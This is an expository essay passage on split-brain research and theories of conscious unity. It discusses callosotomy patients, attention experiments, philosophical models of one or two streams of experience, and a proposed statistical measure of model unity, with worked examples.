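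Shared input may also contribute to the correlation between the hemispheres. In a follow-up study, *Exogenously-driven interhemispheric functional synchrony in the split-brain*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2026) scanned eight patients at rest and during 15 minutes of film. Six of them had no corpus callosum left. The film increased the correlation between the hemispheres, including outside areas for sensation and movement, much as watching the same film can produce correlated activity in two people's brains. This suggests that correlations at rest could also come partly from influences that reach both hemispheres at once, such as scanner noise or a change in arousal.

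Electrical recordings give less clear results. *Lower Interhemispheric Coherence in Adults with Surgically Treated Severe Generalized Epilepsy* (2026) cites an earlier finding that coherence between matching electrodes on the two sides fell after callosotomy. But in *Interhemispheric EEG connectivity before and after callosotomy*, Skinner, Volz and colleagues (2026) compared electrode pairs within and between hemispheres in three patients, and the results did not fully fit this pattern. Pairs within a hemisphere shared significantly more of their variance in all but one recording, including those from before surgery. The exception came from a patient 57 days after a complete cut, when one would expect the difference to be largest. With so few recordings, this may be due to chance, or the brain's activity may take time to settle after surgery.

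### How many fibres, and which ones?

The case of BT, the patient with the 1 cm remnant, is the closest thing to evidence so far on Mason's question of how many connections, and which ones, would join Alice's experience to Bob's. According to Fernandez (2025), in *New findings in split-brain science*, BT's surgeon meant to cut the whole corpus callosum but stopped because a nearby blood vessel was becoming dangerously congested.

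BT combined both what he saw on the two sides and what he felt with his two hands. He was right in nine of ten trials when he had to say whether the experimenter was holding up the same number of fingers on each side, and in all ten when he had to transfer a touch from one hand to the other. The researchers had expected him to combine only what he saw, since the splenium mainly carries visual information.

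A centimetre of splenium can therefore be enough for all the abilities tested, but it still contains a great many connections. The whole corpus callosum has about 250 million fibres, so if BT had kept only 1 per cent of them, he would have 2.5 million. We can't tell from his case what one or two synapses, or even a thousand, could do.

It is harder to say which fibres matter. Earlier patients who kept only part of the splenium did show some disconnection, but researchers tested at least some of them within six months of surgery, whereas BT had his first tests almost six years after his. By then his brain may have rerouted signals through the remaining fibres, and Miller says there are signs of unusual routing from front to back. If so, fibres that once carried visual information may now carry other information too. But nobody tested BT soon after his operation, so he may never have had any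 deficits. The lost correlation also did not return in the few patients whom the 2017 study of correlations followed for several years. The earlier patients may instead have kept slightly less of the splenium than BT and fallen below some threshold.

People born without a corpus callosum often show no disconnection, presumably because their brains developed other ways to coordinate. This complicates any answer based on callosal fibres. *Intact Bilateral Resting-State Networks in the Absence of the Corpus Callosum* (2011) reports normal-looking networks across both hemispheres. The important factors seem to be whether information can get from one side to the other by some route and whether the brain has learned to use that route.

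It is risky to apply the number to Alice and Bob because BT's hemispheres had worked together for 22 years before the operation, and each was already used to signals from the other. If a surgeon joined two adult brains with 2.5 million fibres, the brains would have no such history. Even if they eventually learned to exchange information, we could not tell from BT's case how long that would take.

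### What the tests would predict

Nobody has calculated Mason's M or IIT's φ for these patients, but the theories give some idea of what to expect.

| | Mason's test | IIT |
|---|---|---|
| Complete cut, patient looking at ordinary scenes | M for the visual cortex could stay positive | two separate major complexes |
| Complete cut, patient dreaming | M is probably negative if the two hemispheres dream independently | two separate major complexes |
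| 1 cm of splenium left | M could be positive both awake and dreaming | one complex, if the whole still has the highest φ |

The first prediction for Mason's test is that a single model could still fit best, even in a patient who cannot say whether a shape on the left matches one on the right. Cutting the corpus callosum does not change what the eyes send, so the two halves of the patient's visual cortex still receive parts of one scene.

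A positive M would be weak evidence for Pinto's claim that consciousness stays undivided, because two separate viewers of the same scene can also have a positive M. Recording during dreams would be more useful because there would be no shared scene. Even then, structures below the cortex could coordinate the hemispheres, and a positive M would not show whether they did so by passing information between the hemispheres or by sending both the same signal.

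IIT predicts that a complete cut produces two minds, and its exclusion postulate implies that the change is abrupt. At the 2026 symposium, the neuroscientist Christof Koch said that, on this view, severing a few more fibres during the operation would at some moment turn one mind into two. Koch thinks the German patients support this, because BT still seems to have a single mind and the patients with complete cuts seem to have two.

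The patients are compatible with Koch's prediction, but they do not test whether the change is sudden. They had either no fibres left or about a centimetre of them, and a gradual loss of unity between those points would fit equally well. The argument also relies on taking good performance across the hemispheres as a sign of one mind, and Pinto's critics reject that inference when his patients perform well. Testing IIT itself would require at least a rough estimate of φ for the whole brain and for each hemisphere.

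Sienicki and Sienicki propose measuring unity by whether the whole brain predicts later reports better than its parts do. Comparing shapes across the midline suits this measure because neither shape alone determines whether the answer should be "same" or "different", so an accurate answer has to depend on both sides. DDC's answers were no better than chance, so they presumably depended on one side or on guesswork. His score might then be zero or negative for that task but positive for judging whether two lines would meet, in which case unity would depend on the task.

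The existing correlations cannot stand in for M. A correlation compares only two signals at a time, and signals can be correlated even when M is negative. On Mason's figures, for example, this would be true of two viewers who share a scene a third of the time. A correlation can also miss a pattern that a relational model could capture. Suppose that two nodes each have four levels and are always either both at an extreme (1 or 4) or both in the middle (2 or 3), but otherwise vary independently. Their correlation is zero, but a relational model could capture the pattern by treating 1 and 4 as alike and 2 and 3 as alike.

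A direct test would need recordings of the same people, awake and dreaming, before and after a complete callosotomy, with the same nodes each time. If, after surgery, M for the two hemispheres fell below zero only during dreams, that would suggest that the shared scene had been masking a real division. Such recordings will be hard to get because callosotomies have become rare.

### One stream, two or something in between

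Even with complete brain scans and behavioural data, philosophers would disagree about what it is like to be a split-brain patient, because they disagree about what would count as evidence.

On the two-streams view, each hemisphere has its own unified set of experiences, and no experience in one set is unified with any in the other. Bayne rejects this view, but he gives an argument for it that he finds highly plausible. If the patient's experiences of "key" and "ring" were phenomenally unified, she would have an experience of both words. Nothing she says or does suggests that she has one, so the two experiences are not unified.

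In 2003, Bayne and Chalmers replied that, like the viewers of Sperling's grid of letters, the patient might experience both words but be unable to report them together. By 2008, Bayne no longer found this convincing. Sperling's viewers said they had seen more letters than they could name, but split-brain patients don't report seeing more than they can name. It is also not obvious why a limit on reporting would let the patient say "ring" but not "key", which is no harder to say.

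The most vivid support for two streams comes from a patient known as Joe. Experimenters flashed a digit on his left, and he guessed it aloud while his left hand pointed up or down to show whether the guess should be higher or lower. He seems to be playing a game against himself. De Haan and colleagues point out that he could also be one person who knows the digit but has trouble saying it, in which case the game helps him find the word.

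Bayne's main objection to the two-stream view is that the patients are too well integrated. The patient N.G. could not match a pattern in her right hand with one on the left of a screen, but she could match a pattern in her left hand with one on the right. If she had two streams of consciousness with no exchange of information between them, she should have failed at both tasks. Defenders of two streams can answer that information crosses between the hemispheres without any experience being shared, and that the two streams are nearly alike in everyday life. Bayne replies that one subject cannot have two copies of the same experience at once, since nothing would distinguish them. But this assumes that there is only one subject, and two subjects could each have the same kind of experience, just as two people can both have a headache.

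The philosopher Michael Lockwood proposed that the patient's experiences may overlap, an arrangement called partial unity. Suppose she sees "key" with one hemisphere and "ring" with the other, and feels anxiety arising from structures that both hemispheres share. She might then experience "key" together with the anxiety, and "ring" together with the same anxiety, but never "key" together with "ring".

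Partial unity fits the mixture of unity and disunity in the data better than two entirely separate streams of consciousness do, but it is hard to make sense of. Bayne accepts that our inability to imagine what it is like to be a bat is no reason to deny that bats have experiences. He thinks partial unity faces a worse problem, because it is hard even to *conceive* of there being something it is like to have a partially unified mind. If someone experiences A together with C, and B together with C, it seems that they must also experience A and B together. But this intuition comes from people whose experiences are presumably unified, so it may be weak evidence about split-brain patients.

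This pattern arises when model unity is not transitive, meaning that one part of a system can share a model with each of two others that do not share one with each other. Neither Mason's test nor IIT allows such an overlap in its final answer. If partial unity is possible, both would have to assign the source of the anxiety to one side or leave it out.

Pinto and de Haan think a split-brain patient has one stream of consciousness, in which a single subject has all the experiences but cannot combine them. The 2020 review notes that *recurrent processing theory*, which does not tie consciousness to report, allows this. People with intact brains can track moving objects on both sides at once, with each hemisphere following only the objects on its own side, and still seem to have one view of the scene. A failure to combine information therefore does not by itself show that there are two subjects.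 But this also makes the view difficult to refute, since almost any such failure would be compatible with a single subject.

The review suggests an experiment that could provide evidence against the view that a split-brain patient is a single agent. The patient would silently choose one of four options and signal the choice by imagining a particular activity, and researchers would decode the signal from each hemisphere separately. Two independent agents choosing at random would agree about a quarter of the time. Frequent disagreement would be strong evidence against a single agent, but frequent agreement would be weaker evidence for one, because two agents with the same lifelong habits might often choose alike.

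Wafa (2026), in *Hemispheric disparity theory*, argues that the mind is less unified than it seems, even before surgery. In this theory, each hemisphere has a rough map of the whole body and its surroundings, so its higher networks can work with the whole scene. The right hemisphere contributes context and a sense of self, and the left contributes order in time. The two hemispheres' experiences are superimposed, somewhat like the views from two eyes.

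Wafa names three things that make this double experience seem like one. The hemispheres control different things, so they rarely compete. Each can inhibit matching regions in the other. Both also constantly receive feedback from the same body and world. Surgery permanently removes the inhibition and temporarily disrupts the division of control, which would explain why some patients briefly have an "alien hand" that acts against their wishes. Wafa thinks the continuing feedback keeps the patient's experience looking unified.

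The feedback explains well why the hemispheres *behave* consistently. It is much less clear that the feedback explains why two experiences would seem like one from the inside. Alice and Bob can cook a meal together, with different jobs and constant feedback from the same kitchen, without either mistaking the other's experience for their own. Wafa would also need to specify what an observer should find if the unity were real and not merely apparent. Without that, it is hard to see how evidence from the patients could favour Wafa's proposal over the views of Sperry or Pinto.

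**Switching.** Bayne prefers a model from the psychologist Jerre Levy, in which consciousness moves from one hemisphere to the other, usually along with attention. At any moment, the patient has a single, fully unified experience. She is conscious of "key" and then of "ring", but never of both at once, and the change is too quick for her or anyone else to notice.

Levy and colleagues joined the left half of one face to the right half of another and showed the result to split-brain patients. The patients mostly chose the face on the left when they had to point to the one they had seen, and the face on the right when they had to name it. On the vast majority of trials they gave only one response, and the other hemisphere showed no sign of disagreeing, such as the occasional frown one might expect if it had been conscious of a different face.

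DDC's results fit this model fairly well. He failed when two shapes appeared on opposite sides at the same time, but had some success when they appeared one after the other, which would give consciousness time to move between hemispheres. The results with tilted lines are harder to explain, because patients can relate lines on opposite sides even when they appear together. Bayne could say that the brain combines the lines before either hemisphere becomes conscious of them.

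One would also expect patients to notice such sudden changes in what they see, but they rarely mention any. Bayne compares them to people with *neglect*, who ignore one side of space after brain damage. In one study, people with neglect imagined standing in the cathedral square in Milan and left out the buildings on their left. When they imagined facing the other way, they named those buildings and left out the ones they had just named, without noticing the inconsistency. So people can miss large changes in their own experience, though this does not show that split-brain patients do.

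If Levy is right that a patient's consciousness alternates between hemispheres, averaging over a long recording would hide the alternation by giving one value of M for both phases. Researchers would first have to sort the observations by which hemisphere was dominant at the time.

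## One brain in different states of attention

An intact brain may need the same kind of sorting. Someone reading on a train may ignore the conversation behind her until she hears her own name, and then follow every word while her eyes keep moving down the page. Her brain regions and the fibres between them are the same, but the regions' joint activity has probably changed.

Mason thinks that a brain can function in different *modes*, each with its own joint distribution, and that parts may gain model unity in one mode and lose it in another. He suggests that if two parts of Bob's brain were like the rows from mismatched photographs, attention might make them regular enough for a single model to fit both. This could happen without any connection forming or breaking, because M depends only on the distribution.

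But he does not expect any change of mode to give sight and hearing a single primary model, even when someone attends to a speaker's lips and voice together. A change of mode could unite only parts whose states already mean similar things, such as two areas of visual cortex.

Mason does not define a mode. Experimenters have to identify a mode by something other than how regular the observations look, such as the task, an instruction about where to attend, or the stage of sleep. Otherwise, an experimenter could take the mismatched photographs and keep only the observations in which the two rows happened to look alike. M might well be positive for these, but only because of how the experimenter chose them.

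### Measuring a change of mode

To measure how much a change of mode affects model unity, Mason suggests adding up the changes in μ over all partitions:

D(P, P′) = Σ |μ(partition, P) − μ(partition, P′)|

Here P and P′ are the joint distributions in the two modes. Mason offers the formula as something one could try, but he doesn't use it in any of his experiments.

D can be large even when the verdict has not changed. The illustrative values below are for three regions, A, B and C. They leave out the division into three separate parts, on the assumption that it never has the lowest μ.

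| | At rest | Watching | Drowsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ for A against B and C | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| μ for B against A and C | 1.0 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| μ for C against A and B | 1.5 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| M | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| D, compared with rest | 0 | 3.4 | 0.5 |

D between rest and watching is 0.1 + 1.6 + 1.7 = 3.4 bits, yet the system has model unity in both modes. It loses that unity in drowsiness, where D from rest is only 0.5 bits. Model unity depends only on whether the lowest μ is below zero, so someone interested in unity should report M for each mode, along with the partition that produces it.

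D also magnifies small errors. The minimum EFE of the whole system enters every μ, so with six nodes, an error in it is counted 202 times, once for each partition. Mason's search once missed a minimum by 0.03 bits. If it missed by that much for the whole system in one of two identical modes, D would be 202 × 0.03 ≈ 6 bits instead of zero. Sampling errors add up in a similar way, because absolute values cannot cancel out. To find out how large D can be by chance, a researcher could repeatedly assign the observations to the two modes at random and recalculate D each time.

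### Broadcasting across the brain

Mason connects changes of mode with *global workspace theory*, which Stanislas Dehaene and others developed. As de Haan and colleagues summarise it, specialised parts of the brain process information unconsciously, and the information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to a central workspace, mainly in frontal regions. Many other processes, including speech and planning, can then use it. Mason emphasises that the workspace also controls what enters it, by mobilising some activities and suppressing others. He reasons that this control could make the activity of related regions more or less regular, so that their model unity comes and goes.

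One could test the link by showing people a faint picture that they notice on some trials and miss on others. The picture would be the same each time, so a shared scene could not explain a difference in M. If Mason is right about the link, M for the regions that receive the broadcast should be higher when people notice the picture, and it should be at least zero if those regions then share a single model.

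A broadcast could easily fail to have this effect. Regions for colour, speech and planning probably do not represent "red" with the same states, so each could receive the information without a single U fitting them all. Their mutual information would rise, but M could stay negative, as Mason expects for sight and hearing. A workspace often connects very different kinds of regions, so the link may need higher models, for which Mason has not defined M.

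The two theories also differ on the ignored conversation on the train. In global workspace theory, the reader is not conscious of it because her brain does not broadcast it. A negative M implies only that the region processing the conversation has a separate interpretation. There could be no experience of the conversation, or an experience that is not unified with the reader's. Mason would need a further criterion to tell losing awareness of something from having a divided experience of it.

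M can also vary with attention only up to a point. Someone who concentrates on the left side of a garden usually still seems to see the right side in the same view. If M for the visual cortex fell below zero whenever attention narrowed, Mason's theory would suggest that the view was no longer a single experience.

### One focus of attention or two

De Haan and colleagues think global workspace theory seems to imply that a split-brain patient has two conscious agents, since each hemisphere has its own frontal hub, although the theory is not very explicit about this. If attention controls what enters the workspace, it matters whether these patients have one attention system or two.

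Holtzman, Sidtis and colleagues (1981), in *Dissociation of Spatial Information for Stimulus Localization and the Control of Attention*, tested two patients, P.S. and J.W., after surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum. The patients looked at a dot between two three-by-three grids. A digit appeared briefly in one cell, and they pressed a key to show whether it was odd or even. On most trials, an X had appeared 1.5 seconds earlier to indicate the correct cell. In some blocks, the X was in the same grid as the digit. In others, it was in the matching cell of the opposite grid, so one hemisphere saw the X and the other saw the digit.

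A correct cue made the patients faster and a misleading one made them slower, and the pattern was similar in both kinds of block. J.W. averaged 1.26 seconds with a correct cue in the opposite grid and 1.64 seconds when the digit appeared next to the cell indicated. The cue therefore seems to have directed his attention to a particular cell, not just to the other side. The evidence for this is weaker for P.S., who was as fast when the digit appeared further from the cell indicated as when the cue was correct. Each patient's averages for misleading cues also come from only seven trials.

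The same patients then saw two X's, 1.5 seconds apart, and had to say whether they were in matching cells. When both X's were on one side, J.W. was right 93 per cent of the time and P.S. 83 per cent. When they were on opposite sides, the scores fell to 56 and 64 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The delay did not help J.W., whereas DDC, the patient of Pinto and colleagues, had some success with items shown one after the other. J.W.'s brain could use a position on one side to direct attention to the other, but he could not compare the two positions.

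*Perceptual and Attentional Processes Following Callosal Section in Humans* (Gazzaniga, 1987) reviews a later experiment in which J.W. waited for a digit to appear in one of two boxes, one on each side. Two arrows, one for each hemisphere, pointed either to the same box or to opposite boxes. When the arrows disagreed, he responded about as slowly as when he saw X's that gave no direction. If each hemisphere controlled its own attention, he should have been able to prepare for both boxes at once and respond faster.

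The hemispheres also seem to draw on a common pool of mental resources. J.W. and another patient, V.P., learned a list of words with each hemisphere. The hemisphere with ten words to learn recognised them better when the other hemisphere had a shorter list. The difference was statistically significant for J.W. and for the two patients together, but not for V.P. alone.

**Visual search.** In 1989, a team led by Steven Luck, which included Gazzaniga, reported that each hemisphere seemed to scan its own side independently. *Independent Attentional Scanning in the Separated Hemispheres of Split-Brain Patients* (Luck, Hillyard and colleagues, 1994) followed this up, and *Interhemispheric integration in visual search* (Shipp, 2011) describes the method. Four patients looked for a red square joined to a blue one among upside-down copies of the same pair. Each display had two, four or eight items,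 either all on one side or half on each. The researchers measured how much each additional item added to the response time.

| | Items on both sides | Items on one side |
|---|---|---|
| Split-brain patients | 27.8 ms per item | 49.2 ms per item |
| Control group | 39.4 ms per item | 44.7 ms per item |

If both hemispheres scan at once and each has half the items, the time per item should fall by half, from 49.2 to 24.6 milliseconds. The patients came close to this, while the controls showed only a small, non-significant gain when items were on both sides. On the rates Shipp gives, Luck's patients searched two-sided displays nearly twice as fast as they searched one-sided ones, but only about 1.4 times as fast as the controls. *Guided Visual Search Is a Left-Hemisphere Process in Split-Brain Patients* overstates the second comparison, describing the patients as twice as fast as normal observers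 in two-sided displays.

Shipp notes that the one-sided displays were twice as crowded, which could have slowed the search. But the controls saw the same displays and slowed much less, so crowding is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Surgery also stops the corpus callosum from bringing each hemisphere the items on its own side, so fewer items compete with the target in that hemisphere.

Shipp tested six students with intact brains, using evenly spaced items. When there was a target, they scanned 21 per cent faster if the items were on both sides, but without a target the gain was only 5 per cent and not significant. He concludes that the first stage of search, which picks out likely locations, works largely within each hemisphere, and that the hemispheres share a second stage, which inspects those locations. Some of the patients' advantage may therefore come from a division that exists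 before surgery. But the patients' gain was 77 per cent, so the operation probably separates something more.

The two hemispheres also search differently. *Guided Visual Search Is a Left-Hemisphere Process in Split-Brain Patients* found that, in three patients, only the left hemisphere could limit its search to the relevant items, even when the right hemisphere searched faster.

Later evidence is also mixed. The 2020 review by de Haan and colleagues lists visual search among the tasks that the hemispheres seem to do independently, but cueing among those they seem to share. The hemispheres also seem to share the *attentional blink*, in which people often miss a second target that comes shortly after a first. The review also describes a study of the P300, an electrical signal that may reflect conscious processing of a target. The signal was smaller when targets appeared on both sides at once,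 which suggests some integration between the hemispheres. "Attention" probably covers several processes, and the operation seems to divide the scanning of items more than the choice of where to attend.

### Attention, perception and models

These experiments help separate three claims. Unity of attention means that one process selects what the whole system deals with next. Unity of perception means that the perceived contents belong to one experience, although experiments show more directly whether the person can compare those contents. Model unity concerns only which relational models best fit the activity.

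| | Attention | What is perceived | Model unity |
|---|---|---|---|
| J.W. with cues and positions | one focus | no reliable comparison across the midline | not measured |
| Intact person tracking objects on both sides | one focus per hemisphere | seems to be one scene | not measured |
| Two people watching one film | each directs their own | two views | possible |

The case of J.W. shows that a common focus of attention does not make the contents of both sides available together. The reverse happens in tracking tasks, where people can follow about twice as many moving objects when the objects are spread over both sides as when they are all on one side, yet still seem to see one scene. Unified attention could also raise M without the hemispheres exchanging any visual information, if a structure below the cortex sent both hemispheres the same signal to attend.

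### How attention changes correlations

Recordings from intact monkeys show that attention often reduces the correlations between neurons, although one might expect it to bind them together and increase the correlations. *Attentional modulation of neuronal variability in circuit models of cortex* analyses an experiment in which two monkeys had electrodes in both hemispheres in V4, an area of visual cortex. Striped patterns flashed on the left and right of a screen while the monkeys looked at a point between them. A cue before each block of trials indicated which side to attend to, and the monkeys earned a reward by looking at the pattern whose angle changed.

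The design is good because it changes only where the monkey attends, while the pictures and the direction of gaze stay the same. The researchers measured the *spike count correlation*, which is how much two neurons tend to fire more or less than usual on the same trials. Across 3,170 recorded units, attention increased firing rates but significantly lowered these correlations.

*Attention stabilizes the shared gain of V4 populations* uses a statistical model that attributes much of the correlation to a few hidden signals that strengthen or weaken the responses of many neurons at once. The two most important signals each affect a different hemisphere and are nearly uncorrelated, even though the monkeys' hemispheres had not been surgically separated. When a monkey attends to one side, the signal in the hemisphere that sees that side becomes steadier, so the neurons there vary less together.

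Attention can also raise correlations. Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial Attention Modulates Spike Count Correlations and Granger Causality*, recorded distant neurons that responded to separate parts of the scene, in the primary visual cortex of two monkeys watching for a change of colour. Attention increased the correlations between these neurons but reduced *Granger causality*. Both are common measures of how closely neurons are linked, and Granger causality measures how well one signal's past helps to predict another's future.

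*Population Coupling of V1 and V4 Neurons* (2026) measures how closely a neuron's activity follows that of the neurons around it. The raw average of this coupling was lower when monkeys attended to the part of the scene that the neuron responds to than when they attended elsewhere (48 versus 59 in the primary visual cortex, V1, and 72 versus 81 in V4).

"More attention, more unity" does not follow from any of this, but neither does "more attention, less unity". Spike count correlations usually describe how neurons vary while the picture stays the same, whereas Mason's distribution covers many different scenes. Over a varied recording, the covariance of two neurons is the sum of two components:

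total covariance = covariance of their average responses to different scenes + average covariance over repeats of each scene

Suppose, for illustration, that attention strengthens the neurons' responses and raises the scene component from 0.4 to 0.6, while the component for repeats falls from 0.3 to 0.1. The total stays at 0.7, although the neurons now vary much less together when the same scene is repeated. The total does not determine M, which depends on whether one pair of tables fits all the nodes. Researchers would have to fit the relational models in each condition to find out how attention affects M.

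### Attention moves faster than the data

Even for six nodes, Mason used 410 observations, which would take almost 14 minutes to collect at one brain scan every two seconds. But if people inspect items one at a time, the control group's search rates imply that attention can pass over eight items in about a third of a second. Faster recordings do not solve the problem of collecting enough data in that time, because measurements a few milliseconds apart are nearly identical and add little information about the distribution.

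Researchers can instead collect many short moments with the same cue and treat them as one mode. They should use the same number of observations for each mode, since the errors in μ depend on sample size. But attention varies even when the cue stays the same. In the V4 model, the signals fluctuated both within a tenth of a second and over seconds.

*Attentional fluctuations induce shared variability in macaque primary visual cortex* describes an experiment in which monkeys saw identical sequences of images repeatedly while attending to the stimulus that the recorded neurons responded to, to another stimulus, or to both. Correlations between neurons were highest when the monkeys had to attend to both, and did not differ significantly between the other two conditions. One would expect this if attention wanders between the two stimuli when both matter, strengthening or weakening the responses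 of many neurons together.

Mixing two modes can create a relationship that exists in neither. Suppose that two nodes are each "high" 90 per cent of the time in one mode and 10 per cent of the time in another, and that they are independent within each mode. If a recording contains equal amounts of both modes, both nodes are high with probability (0.81 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.41, and both are low with the same probability. They therefore match 82 per cent of the time, and their mutual information is about 0.32 bits. A relational model can capture this kind of regularity.

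Mixing can also hide a relationship, as it would for two viewers who share less than about half of what they see.

It is also unclear what the distribution of a very short mode would be. If a mode lasts half a second, the brain visits only a tiny fraction of the mode's possible states. The distribution would have to describe what the brain tends to do whenever it is in that mode, or what it would do if it stayed there. Repeated trials can provide evidence about that tendency. Mason had hoped to do without IIT, but relying on what the brain would do brings his theory closer to it.
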